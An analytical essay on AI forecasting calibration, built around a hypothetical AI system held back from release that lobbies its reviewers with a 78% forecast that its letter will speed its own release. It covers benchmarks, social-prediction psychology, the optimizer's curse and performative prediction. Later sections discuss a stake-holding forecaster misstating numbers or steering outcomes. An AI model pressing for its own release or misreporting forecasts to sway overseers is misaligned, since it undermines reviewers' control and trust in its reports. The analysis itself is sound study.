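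Nel (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, which tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of questions from the US prediction market Kalshi. The models answered 300 questions that closed in October and November 2025. They saw only each question and its resolution rules, answered yes or no, and then gave the probability of "yes". Nel reports an expected calibration error of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 0.284 and 0.395 for the other four, with GPT-5.2 having the highest error.

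Those four figures are probably misleading. GPT-5.2 answered "yes" to only 69 of the 300 questions but gave a number of 50% or higher on 299 of them. It apparently stated its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so Nel's calculation would have treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". If the numbers are read as GPT-5.2's confidence in its own answers, they average 80%, compared with an accuracy of 65%. That 15-point overconfidence is much smaller than an ECE of 0.395 suggests. The other three models show the same mismatch to a lesser degree.

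Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have followed the instruction, and its forecasts were too extreme in both directions. It gave 60 events a chance of 70% or more, averaging 84%, and 38 of them (63%) happened. It gave 36 events a chance below 10%, averaging 5%, and 7 of them (19%) happened. Of its 24 forecasts between 70% and 80%, the range that includes 78%, 13 came true. Its Brier score was 0.227, barely better than the 0.24 it would have scored by always giving the base rate of 40%. A system that can search for news may be better calibrated.

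Forecasting agents can also be too cautious. In *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (2026), Schwarz, a co-founder of FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, describes four forecasts by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. One question, posed as of October 2025, was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's election for mayor. The agent put the chance at 25%, but more than 2 million people voted. It had noted that 1.1 million people voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters, which gives 1.34 million, but it called the ratio unstable.

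In two other cases, the agent identified how an event might happen but gave it a very low probability. It described how the UN Security Council could adopt a ceasefire resolution and put the chance at 8%. The Council then adopted one in that way. The agent also named pressures that could lead the US and Venezuelan governments to talk directly, but gave confirmed contact a 10% chance. Trump called Maduro the following month. The fourth case is ordinary overconfidence. The agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8%, and it fell by about 5%.

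These cases come from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, so they don't show how often it is too cautious. An audit of a perfectly calibrated forecaster's worst forecasts would also find some misses like these. The New York calculation was less decisive than Schwarz suggests, since 1.34 million is only 3% above the threshold and the ratio was uncertain. An estimate somewhat above 50% would have been reasonable. Still, the cases are a good reason to read an agent's analysis as well as its final number.

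### What can inflate the scores

Waiting for events takes months, so researchers often use backtests, in which a system answers old questions as though it did not know what came next. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how the answers can leak into such tests. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher reuses the question in 2025 because its answer is now known. The answer must be no, because a yes could not be known until 2026, when she would have turned 100. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in a similar way.

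Search engines can leak answers too. Paleka and colleagues limited a search to pages from January to September 2024 and still found one that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced in October. A model may also know about events after its official training cutoff, the date its knowledge is supposed to end. Two of the five models in KalshiBench had a stated cutoff in October 2025, the month the first questions closed. Such a leak would normally improve a model's score, so it probably doesn't explain poor calibration.

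ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments collect forecasts before the events, which rules out leaked outcomes but not copied forecasts. ForecastBench supplies the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, and Dominus calculates that a system submitting that price unchanged would score 70.93 on market questions. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better.

Cassi's 76.6 is well above the copying score, but it is hard to be sure that the system adds anything to the market price. Dominus tested 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, and none beat the market by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's result would be convincing if it were the only one tested (*p* = 0.004), and Dominus defends considering it alone because the institute had already singled Cassi out. But the institute did so because of Cassi's high score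 on the same leaderboard, so the test isn't independent and the *p*-value probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Scores also depend on the choice of questions. In about half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price is within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already regard the outcome as nearly settled. Success on these questions is weak evidence that a system can forecast a disputed release decision. Paleka and colleagues add that some strategies win tournaments without good judgement. Before an evenly matched election, for example, a forecaster could assume that one candidate will win and answer all related questions accordingly, which would produce an outstanding score half the time. In a tournament with hundreds of entrants, a single victory may owe a lot to luck.

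### Public events and the 78% claim

The 78% claim differs from a typical tournament question on four points:

| | Public-event question | The 78% claim |
|---|---|---|
| Similar past cases | Often many, such as earlier elections or years of prices | Few delayed releases, and perhaps none with a similar letter |
| Public information | News, statistics and sometimes a market price | Much of the reviewers' reasoning is private |
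| Feedback | Hundreds of questions settle within months | One decision, which may take months |
| Forecaster's influence on the outcome | Usually none | The forecast is about the system's own action |

The evidence is clearest for the effect of information. ForecastBench's organisers run the same models on the same market questions with and without the market price. Dominus found that the price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs, typically by almost 16 points. Without it, these models had a median score of 51.5, hardly better than saying 50% every time. A market price is unusually useful information, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse a system forecasts when it doesn't know what its reviewers think, but it does show that the same model can forecast well or almost uselessly depending on the information it has.

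Similar past cases plausibly help AI systems forecast, but the forecasting tests do not isolate their effect. AI systems matched superforecasters on ForecastBench's database questions in May 2026, before Cassi's system overtook them on market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that language models have an advantage on database questions because they can look up large amounts of data and work out base rates, but the two kinds of question also differ in other ways. Yax and colleagues provide more direct evidence from factual questions, where their models' confidence became a worse guide to accuracy as the questions became less like the training data.

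Forecasts about AI itself may be less reliable than other forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts think these errors are related and need not continue, while others suspect that base rates work badly in a field that changes so fast. Either way, a good record of forecasting elections only partly supports trusting a forecast about releasing an AI model.

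Feedback can help, but how much it contributed to the tournament results is unknown. Developers can give a bot a snapshot of past data, change its instructions and rerun the same questions as often as they like. Hindustan Times notes that it is unclear whether such methods are decisive. In the experiments on agents' own tasks, feedback helped some models choose jobs better but barely changed GPT-4.1's choices.

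The tournaments can't show how a forecaster's influence on the outcome affects its accuracy, because a bot that predicts Tesla's deliveries has no practical way to change them. In principle, such influence can remove the incentive for honesty that proper scoring rules provide.

The 78% claim is conditional on the system sending its letter. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

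Predictions about the effect of a decision are even harder to check, because no one can observe what would have happened if the decision had been different. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and compare the results. This would test whether a model can predict the effect of an action in the game, though people's reactions to a letter may be much harder to predict.

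## Why people's reactions in unfamiliar situations are hard to predict

The 78% claim is largely a prediction about people. Whether a letter speeds up release depends on how the reviewers read it, what they say to one another and what they had already planned to do. People make predictions like this about each other all the time, and psychologists have measured how often they come true.

### Confidence about other people

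*The overconfidence effect in social prediction* (Dunning, Griffin and colleagues, 1990) reports five studies in which people predicted how a particular person would respond to hypothetical dilemmas, in laboratory situations and in everyday life. Each situation had two possible responses, and the predictors stated how likely they were to be right. According to Open Textbooks' *Overconfidence* (2016), some students made predictions about a stranger they had just interviewed and others about their roommate.

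Accuracy was well below confidence for every type of situation, whether or not the predictor knew the person. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports overconfidence of roughly 10 to 15 per cent across more than 10,000 judgments in this and a related series of experiments, which also covered people's predictions about themselves. The stated probabilities apparently reflected real confidence. Dunning and colleagues checked this in the fifth study by letting predictors gamble either on their prediction or on a simple chance event.

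They found that people were more overconfident in predictions they were very sure of, and in predictions that someone would do what most people in the same situation don't do. Both may apply to the 78% claim. If reviewers agree to only 20% of such appeals, the odds of success start at 20 to 80. A forecast of 78% means odds of 78 to 22, which are about 14 times higher. To justify that forecast, the system would need evidence about these reviewers that is about 14 times as likely if they will agree as if they won't. A friendly reply to an earlier message is unlikely to be that strong.

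Knowing the reviewers for longer may not help a system predict their reactions much better. In *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, Swann and Gill (1997) found that dating partners and college roommates in longer relationships tended to be more confident in their impressions of each other, but were not consistently more accurate. A system that has exchanged hundreds of messages with its reviewers could have the same problem.

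### One imagined version of the meeting

Part of this overconfidence comes from treating one's own picture of a situation as certain. Griffin, Dunning and Ross (1990) tested this in *The Role of Construal Processes in Overconfident Predictions About the Self and Others*. People read brief descriptions of situations that left out many details, which they had to fill in themselves. They then predicted, for example, how much money someone would spend, and gave a range they thought would contain the true answer.

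The researchers then asked for the estimates again, but told some people to assume that the details they had imagined were exactly right. This should have justified narrower ranges, but their ranges were no narrower than those of people without this assurance, who had apparently already been treating their guesses about the situation as facts. Ranges became wider when the researchers made people think of other ways the situation might look.

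An AI that predicts the effect of its letter also has to fill in details. It might imagine a meeting where the reviewers discuss one technical worry, read the letter and find the worry answered. If that is the meeting that takes place, 78% could be a sensible forecast. But the reviewers might be worried about legal liability, or a senior manager might already have decided. The overall chance of release is the average over these versions, weighted by how likely each one is:

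| What the meeting is about | Chance of this version (%) | Chance of release in this version (%) | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technical worry | 40 | 78 | 31.2 |
| Legal liability | 30 | 30 | 9.0 |
| A decision already made elsewhere | 30 | 10 | 3.0 |
| All versions | 100 | | 43.2 |

These made-up figures show how a forecast can be right about the imagined meeting and still be 35 percentage points too high for the real one.

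Errors in predicting people's reactions are likely to be larger when a description is vague. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found that people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their views and choices was stronger for questions that left more room for interpretation. "Is this system safe enough to release?" can be interpreted in many ways, and an AI that treats the answer as obviously yes may not account for reviewers interpreting the question differently.

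People also find it hard to ignore knowledge that the other person lacks. Newton (1990) asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs and estimate how often a listener would name the song. The tappers expected success about half the time, but listeners named only 3 of 120 songs. The tappers could hear the melody in their heads, while the listeners heard only the taps. Likewise, reviewers read an AI's letter without knowing the AI's reasons for writing it.

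### Forecasting decisions in real conflicts

A disputed release is closer to a negotiation than to a roommate's answer in a questionnaire, because each side reacts to the other. Green and Armstrong studied forecasts of conflicts like this in *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2007). They wrote disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a takeover bid for a telephone company. Participants chose from a short list of possible decisions the one they thought the parties had reached.

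When Green and Armstrong asked people to predict the decisions made in conflicts, experts using their own judgement were right 32% of the time and novices 29%, while picking at random would have been right 28% of the time. The experts were confident anyway, and those with more experience did no better. Green and Armstrong also asked novices to imagine 100 similar conflicts and estimate how many would end in each decision. This didn't help, probably because estimating those frequencies involves the same guesswork as forecasting directly.

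*Role Thinking* (2011) tested the common advice to put oneself in the other person's shoes. Some participants thought through each party's position in nine conflicts before predicting the decisions. Others acted out the conflicts in groups, each playing one party, and the group's decision served as the forecast.

| Method | Conflicts | Correct forecasts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 8 or 9 | 28 |
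| Novices' own judgement | 8 | 29 |
| Experts' own judgement | 8 | 32 |
| Novices thinking through each role | 9 | 33 |
| Experts thinking through each role | 9 | 31 |
| Groups acting out the roles | 9 | 60 |

Acting out a conflict may help predict its result because the result depends on a series of reactions that are hard to work out in advance. If a negotiation takes four steps and a forecaster has an 80% chance of predicting each one, the chance of getting all four right is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. People playing the roles don't have to predict each step, because they can respond to what the other side has just done.

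The advantage of role-playing is large, but the studies used only eight or nine conflicts. Hundreds of forecasts about so few disputes are weaker evidence about disputes in general than the same number spread over many disputes. Green and Armstrong also chose the cases and had long argued for role-playing, so independent tests would be useful. The poor results for unaided judgement are harder to dismiss, because forecasters from several backgrounds did almost no better than chance.

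Copies of an AI could also act out the release meeting, but if they all assume that reviewers respond well to direct appeals, the simulated reviewers will do so. The simulation would be more informative if the people playing the reviewers knew how such decisions are made.

Asking the reviewers what they think is easier than predicting it. According to Chicago Booth, people expected that taking another person's perspective would make their predictions more accurate, but asking the person directly worked much better. Improving such predictions seems to require new information. To find out which argument would persuade the reviewers, the system could ask what they still need to see before they agree to release.

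### When experience makes a judgement trustworthy

Some people do develop reliable intuitions. Experienced nurses can sometimes tell that a premature baby has an infection before blood tests confirm it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of firefighters and other experts, agreed on two conditions for trusting such intuitions. The environment must be regular enough for available cues to predict what happens, and people must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

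A regular environment can still involve luck. Good poker players lose many hands, but some ways of playing reliably improve their chances. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasting and picking individual shares lack this regularity, so even long experience in them doesn't produce trustworthy intuition. They also warn that confidence is a poor sign of accuracy, since people feel confident when their information fits together well, even if it is unreliable.

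The 78% claim might partly meet the condition of regularity. If a developer releases every system that passes a published set of tests, its decisions are easy to predict from the results, and a letter would matter mainly if it helped the system pass. But if the reviewers weigh safety, competition and public opinion differently each time, the same cues may lead to different decisions.

An AI predicting whether a letter will influence a decision has little useful feedback to learn from. It may never have sent such a letter before, and it could wait months for the decision. Even then, it wouldn't know whether the letter had made a difference. An agent that answers thousands of refund requests gets much more useful feedback, because customers respond within hours and many of the cases are similar. Its prediction that a certain message will satisfy a customer could deserve considerable trust,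 even though it is also a prediction about a person.

Lawyers' predictions show how little experience can help when feedback is slow or ambiguous. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or wishful*, asked 481 US lawyers to state the minimum they hoped to achieve in a case heading for trial and their chance of achieving it. Once the cases were over, the results showed that the lawyers had been overconfident overall. Those with more years of experience were no better calibrated. Some of the lawyers had also listed reasons they might fall short, but this didn't improve their calibration.

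*Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that extensive practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that people seldom get such feedback in life. A language model gets little of this feedback from reading, even if it reads about far more negotiations than any lawyer has seen, because most accounts of a negotiation don't record what probability anyone gave to the outcome beforehand or what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A model also can't rely on feedback from other kinds of questions, since learned calibration often fails to carry over to unfamiliar ones.

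### How well language models predict people

Language models can predict some human behaviour very well. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. In a typical survey experiment, some participants read a persuasive message and others do not, and all answer the same question. The effect of the message is the difference between the two groups' average answers.

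The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of a participant and the text the participant would see, and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for many invented participants and compared the average answers with and without the message. GPT-4's predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and at 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in its training data.

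These results are strong evidence that language models can predict something about how people respond to messages. But a correlation can be high even when every predicted effect is too large. If three letters raise support by 2, 4 and 6 percentage points and a model predicts 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is a perfect 1. A user could rely on the model to pick the best letter but not to estimate how much it would help. GPT-4 did tend to overestimate the effects.

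Newer systems learn directly from records of human choices. *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a model trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training better than nearly all the specialised psychological models tested. It also did well when the researchers changed the story or structure of a task.

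Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, questioned how much of Centaur's success at predicting choices came from understanding the tasks. They removed or replaced the instructions and found that Centaur could still predict the original choices fairly well in some cases. It may therefore have relied partly on patterns in earlier choices. These patterns help in a repeated experiment, but when someone makes a decision about a new kind of letter, there are no earlier choices of the same kind to use.

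Models are also worse at predicting how people will divide when they disagree. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions with the real distribution of people's answers in 20 datasets. The best model scored about 41 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming that all answers are equally common. Post-training improved predictions on questions where most people agreed but made them worse on questions where opinions varied. A disputed release is a case where opinions vary, at least among the people who have to decide.

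### Expecting people to be too rational

One reason for such errors may be that models expect people to be more rational than they are. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* by asking several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict people's choices between gambles in a large dataset.

The models' predictions were closer to the choices that maximise expected value than to the choices people made. A gamble's expected value is the average amount it would pay over many tries. For instance, a 60% chance of $100 is worth $60 on average, which is more than a certain $50. A model that relies on expected value will predict that people take the gamble, although many prefer the certain $50.

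People, like the models, tend to assume wrongly that others choose rationally. When the models inferred someone's preferences from that person's choices, their conclusions closely matched those of human judges. A model's description of people could therefore sound perceptive to a reader who makes the same mistake.

The models in this study date from 2024, and choosing between gambles is much simpler than reviewing an AI system. If newer models make the same assumption about reviewers, they would overrate the effect of a well-argued letter. Reviewers who would be blamed for a bad release may prefer to wait even if they accept every argument in the letter.

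### From average responses to one decision

Most successes in predicting people are predictions of averages over many people. Individual differences partly cancel in an average, so a model can predict the average well while being wrong about most individuals. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Peng and colleagues gave a language model detailed information about real people, including their answers to hundreds of earlier questions, and asked it to predict how each person would respond in 19 new studies. The correlation between predicted and real responses averaged only about 0.2.

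More detailed information about people can make predictions much more accurate on some questions. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park and colleagues, 2024) based its simulated people on two-hour interviews with participants. The simulated people reproduced about 69% of the participants' answers to a large social survey, while the participants repeated about 81% of their own answers two weeks later. These questions covered established attitudes and facts about the participants' lives, whereas the reviewers may not yet have a settled attitude to a letter from an AI asking for its own release.

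Even a perfect prediction of the average reviewer's view would leave the committee's decision uncertain. If each of five reviewers independently has a 60% chance of supporting release, the chance of a majority is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683,

or 68%. If release needs all five votes, the chance is 0.6⁵, or 8%. If the chair decides alone, it is 60%. The same average can thus mean very different chances of release, depending on a rule that the system may not know. Reviewers also talk to each other, so one influential sceptic could change several votes at once.

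*Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, on the Social Science Prediction Platform, describes a study by the psychologist Don Moore that compares how overconfident people and language models are about such social judgements. Both guessed how others had answered survey questions, then estimated their own and others' performance. No results had been reported by October 2026, and the platform was inviting forecasts of them until 30 November.

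*The trouble with overconfidence* (2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence, and Moore's study measures all three. Overestimation is exaggerating how well one did, overplacement is exaggerating how well one did compared with others, and overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. On difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance but wrongly think they did worse than others, so the study may not produce a single answer about which group is more overconfident.

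### When both sides expect to win

Researchers usually need to know the outcome to tell whether a forecast was overconfident. They don't need to know it for a debate with one winner, because the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) used this fact in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. They held 60 three-round debates on public policy between pairs drawn from ten language models. After each round, both models privately stated their chances of winning.

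If one side gives itself a chance of *A* per cent and the other *B* per cent, their average overconfidence is

(*A* + *B* − 100) / 2.

This holds whatever the true chances are and whoever wins. If a draw is possible, the two true chances add up to less than 100%, so the overconfidence is even greater. The models' average stated chance was 72.9% at the start, which is overconfident by 22.9 points. By the final round, the average had risen to about 83%, and the overconfidence to about 33 points.

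In 61.7% of the debates, both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance of winning. At least one of them had to be badly wrong, though this method can't show which one. Average confidence also rose during the debates. A strong argument should raise one side's chances and lower the other's by the same amount, so the average should have stayed at 50% throughout. Both sides seem to have given more weight to their own arguments than to their opponent's.

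Models became more confident even when they debated copies of themselves, so differences in ability don't explain the result. Their average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2% in these debates. When the researchers told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, it still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Arguing for a position may have made the models more confident in it, which would fit Kumaran's finding that confidence follows commitment to an answer.

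The same check could work for the held-back system. Someone could ask a second copy to write to the reviewers in favour of further delay, then ask each copy how likely its side is to prevail by the deadline if the reviewers receive both letters. If the first gives 78% and the second gives 70%, their answers add up to 148%, which shows before the decision is made that the two are overconfident by 24 points on average. If their answers add up to 100%, both could still be wrong.

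### When the deciding fact is hidden

Release may also depend on information that the reviewers have and the system lacks, such as a promise to a regulator or an unpublished test result. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested models' confidence about a hidden fact with a variant of chess. Each player tries to capture the opponent's royal piece, which is the king at first. From their fourth turn, players can secretly transfer royal status to another piece, and they can do so again after 15 more moves.

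On every turn, the model chose a move and stated the probability that each of several enemy pieces was the royal one. Its opponent was a program that followed fixed rules and did not adapt to the model. The software recorded every secret transfer, so Joshi could check the model's probabilities after the game.

Joshi tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite most thoroughly. In 62 captures, it had given the captured piece at least a 50% chance of being royal. If those probabilities had been calibrated, at least 31 of the pieces should have been royal, but only one was. The result was similar in two separate batches of games, with 0 correct out of 22 in one and 1 out of 40 in the other. Four other configurations did better, though on far fewer captures:

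| Model | Correct high-confidence captures | Success rate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 1.6 | 0.3–8.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14.3 | 4.0–39.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 | 29.2 | 14.9–49.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, longer output limit | 4 of 10 | 40.0 | 16.8–68.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50.0 | 21.5–78.5 |

The intervals for the first three lie below 50%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain their poor results. The last two had too few captures to show whether they were overconfident. The table also doesn't establish that stronger models are better calibrated, since most of the differences between neighbouring rows could be due to luck.

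When Flash-Lite captured a piece, its stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.145, much worse than the 0.020 it would have scored by giving each of the opponent's remaining pieces an equal chance of being royal. The 0.020 score also implies that only about 2% of captured pieces were royal, roughly the same as the 1.6% among its high-confidence captures. Its high confidence therefore seems to have been almost useless for predicting which captures would succeed.

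It is less clear that the hidden information caused the problem. Joshi notes that another test, ConfidenceBench, had ranked Flash-Lite as the worst calibrated of 15 models, but argues that a generally overconfident model would do badly everywhere, whereas about 99% of Flash-Lite's excess error came from its high-confidence captures. But when a predicted event doesn't happen, a forecast of 70% adds 0.49 to the error on the Brier score and a forecast of 10% adds only 0.01, so confident mistakes would produce most of the excess error in any very overconfident model.

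The task may also have been almost impossible. Once the opponent could transfer royal status between pieces, none of the methods Joshi tested reliably beat equal probabilities, not even a purpose-built tracker with access to the game's internal state. The opponent timed its transfers almost at random, so there was little way to know when one had happened. If a transfer was known to have happened, visible features of the board were a good guide to which piece had received royal status. That piece was among the top three candidates 83.1% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a simple baseline.

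That excuses the inaccurate guesses, but not the high confidence. An AI could likewise understand how reviewers usually respond to a new safety concern but have no way of knowing whether one has just come up. If so, it should give a less certain forecast, however well it understands the reviewers.

A win can hide this kind of error. In one game, Flash-Lite gave one piece a 70% chance of being royal, another a 20% chance, and a third no chance. It captured the third piece for ordinary tactical reasons and won because that piece was the royal one.

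## What changes when the forecaster chooses the action and wants the result

The errors described so far could all occur if the system were forecasting the result of somebody else's letter. But the held-back system picks its own plan, shows its number to the people who decide, and may favour one result. When a forecaster picks the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, even if the forecaster has no interest in the result. Showing people the number can change the outcome it describes. A forecaster with a stake in the decision also has a reason to misstate the number. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

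### Choosing the plan that looks best

Suppose the system considers ten ways to speed up release, each with a true 55% chance of working. Its estimates are right on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between 40% and 70%. The system picks the plan with the highest estimate.

The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, averages 1.54. The highest of the ten estimates therefore averages

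55 + 1.54 × 15 = 78.1%.

The system made no systematic mistake about any plan, but it picked the plan whose error happened to be the largest, so it reports a 78% chance of success for a plan whose actual chance is 55%.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. The forum page *Optimizer's curse* quotes their illustration, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85. With the 55% plans, the excess grows as the system compares more of them:

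| Plans compared | Largest standard normal draw, on average | Highest estimate, on average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 67.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 78.1 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 85.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 92.6 |

The last row is approximate, because errors of this kind would push some estimates above 100%. Still, an agent that drafts a hundred letters before choosing one is more exposed to such errors than a person who thinks of three.

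An evaluator who averages all the estimates won't notice anything wrong. Over 100 such decisions, the system makes 1,000 estimates, which average 55%, and about 55% of the 1,000 plans would work if tried. But people act only on the 100 winning plans, whose estimates average 78%, and only about 55 of those plans work. Tests that assign tasks to an agent and ask for its chances, like the programming studies, largely leave out this effect. To detect it, an evaluator has to keep a separate record of the plans the system chose itself.

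Averaging nine independent estimates of each plan would cut the standard deviation to 5 points and the winner's average to about 63%. Nine answers from the same model probably share most of their errors, though, so averaging them would help much less.

The expected disappointment is also smaller when the plans' true values are further apart, as Smith and Winkler confirm in a 2007 correction to some of their figures. With two equally good plans and the same 15-point errors, the winning estimate is too high by 8.5 points on average. If one plan is really 30 points better, the average excess is only 3.1 points, because the better plan usually wins despite the errors.

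A forecaster can escape the curse altogether by shrinking each estimate towards the typical success rate before comparing plans. If plans of this kind have true chances that average *m* with a standard deviation of *τ*, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of *σ*, the corrected estimate is

*m* + *w* × (estimate − *m*), where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²).

With *m* = 55, *τ* = 10 and *σ* = 15, *w* is 0.31, and an estimate of 78% becomes 62%, the average true chance of all plans with that estimate. This holds whether the plan was the only candidate or the best of ten, because the other plans' estimates add no information about this one. In the original example every plan has the same chance, so *τ* and *w* are zero and every estimate becomes 55%.

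So the curse affects raw estimates, and a forecaster who already reasons this way has nothing to correct. But *m*, *τ* and *σ* are hard to know. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), by a co-author of a similar paper from 2007, notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can learn the typical value and the spread from the whole set of options. If ten estimates scatter by about 15 points, and errors alone would produce that much scatter, the estimates are no evidence that the plans differ. But the method can't detect an error that all ten estimates share. If every plan wrongly assumes that reviewers respond well to direct appeals, *m* itself is too high.

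### When the forecast changes the outcome

A reviewer who reads that release has a 78% chance may decide it will happen anyway and stop objecting, while another may take the number as pressure and object harder. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. A later survey with the same main title (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) includes both self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions among its examples.

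Proper scoring rules normally give forecasters the best expected score for reporting what they believe, but they assume that the forecaster doesn't influence the outcome. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring makes this assumption, and McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show what goes wrong without it. In one of their linear cases, a forecaster who reports a probability *p* makes the true chance

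*q* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*.

A higher forecast makes the event more likely, but less than one for one. The only report that comes true as stated is 50%, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a report a fixed point and use it as their standard of honesty. The expected Brier score is still (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Substituting for *q* gives

0.2 + 0.2*p*(1 − *p*).

This is highest, and therefore worst, at exactly 50%:

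| Report (%) | True chance after the report (%) | Error (points) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0.200 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 78 | 66.8 | 11.2 | 0.234 |
| 100 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 0.200 |

The only honest report gets the worst score. Exaggerating in either direction makes the event easier to predict, and the forecaster's gain from that is larger than the penalty for a 20-point error.

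The example is not unusual. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the true probability gets the best expected score), the forecaster's influence can take a form whose only fixed point is not the best-scoring report. They also show that if the influence is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then, except for reports of 0% and 100%, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point.

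How far the best-scoring forecast can be from the true chance of success depends on how much the forecast influences that chance. Under the Brier score, the error is at most the slope of the influence (the change in the true chance per point of change in the forecast, 0.6 in the example) times the forecast's distance from 50%. If moving the forecast by 10 points moves the true chance by 1 point, the slope is 0.1 and the error can't exceed 5 points. At a slope of 0.5, it can reach 25 points. A forecaster whose number barely sways the reviewers therefore has little incentive of this kind to misreport.

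A forecaster that reports only fixed points can still have several to choose from. In another of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once readers had acted on them. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so 10% and 90% score equally well, and better than 60%, although the depositors would much prefer 10%.

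These results describe what would earn the best score. They don't show that any existing model manipulates events in this way, and a model trained only on questions it can't influence gets no reward for learning to do so. The danger arises if developers train a model on the outcomes of forecasts that people have read and acted on.

In that case, how the model learns matters. Perdomo and colleagues study retraining, in which the developer fits the model to the outcomes that followed its last forecasts, treats those outcomes as given, and repeats. In the linear example, a report of 78% makes the true chance 66.8%, which becomes the next report. That report makes the true chance 60.1%, and the reports continue through 56.0% and 53.6% towards the honest 50%. Retraining needs many similar cases, which a developer with a handful of release decisions doesn't have.

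Another possibility is a special scoring rule. For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules under which the best report is arbitrarily close to a fixed point. The drawback is that the stakes vary enormously. Accuracy near 67% might matter vastly more than accuracy near 50%, and a model trained this way could become inaccurate where the stakes are low. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proposes a simpler class of rules for yes-or-no forecasts that removes the incentive to manipulate, in a model that also includes audits. For a single decision, it is easier to seal the forecast until the reviewers have decided, so that the number can't influence them, though the letter still may.

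### Forecasts about plans that nobody tries

A sealed forecast can't help anyone choose between plans. If people use forecasts to choose, they affect which plan goes ahead, and nobody can check those made for the rejected plans.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this can reward an expert for lying. In its example, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever a prediction market rates as more likely to make a profit. The market currently puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, and it pays experts for improving on its forecasts. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

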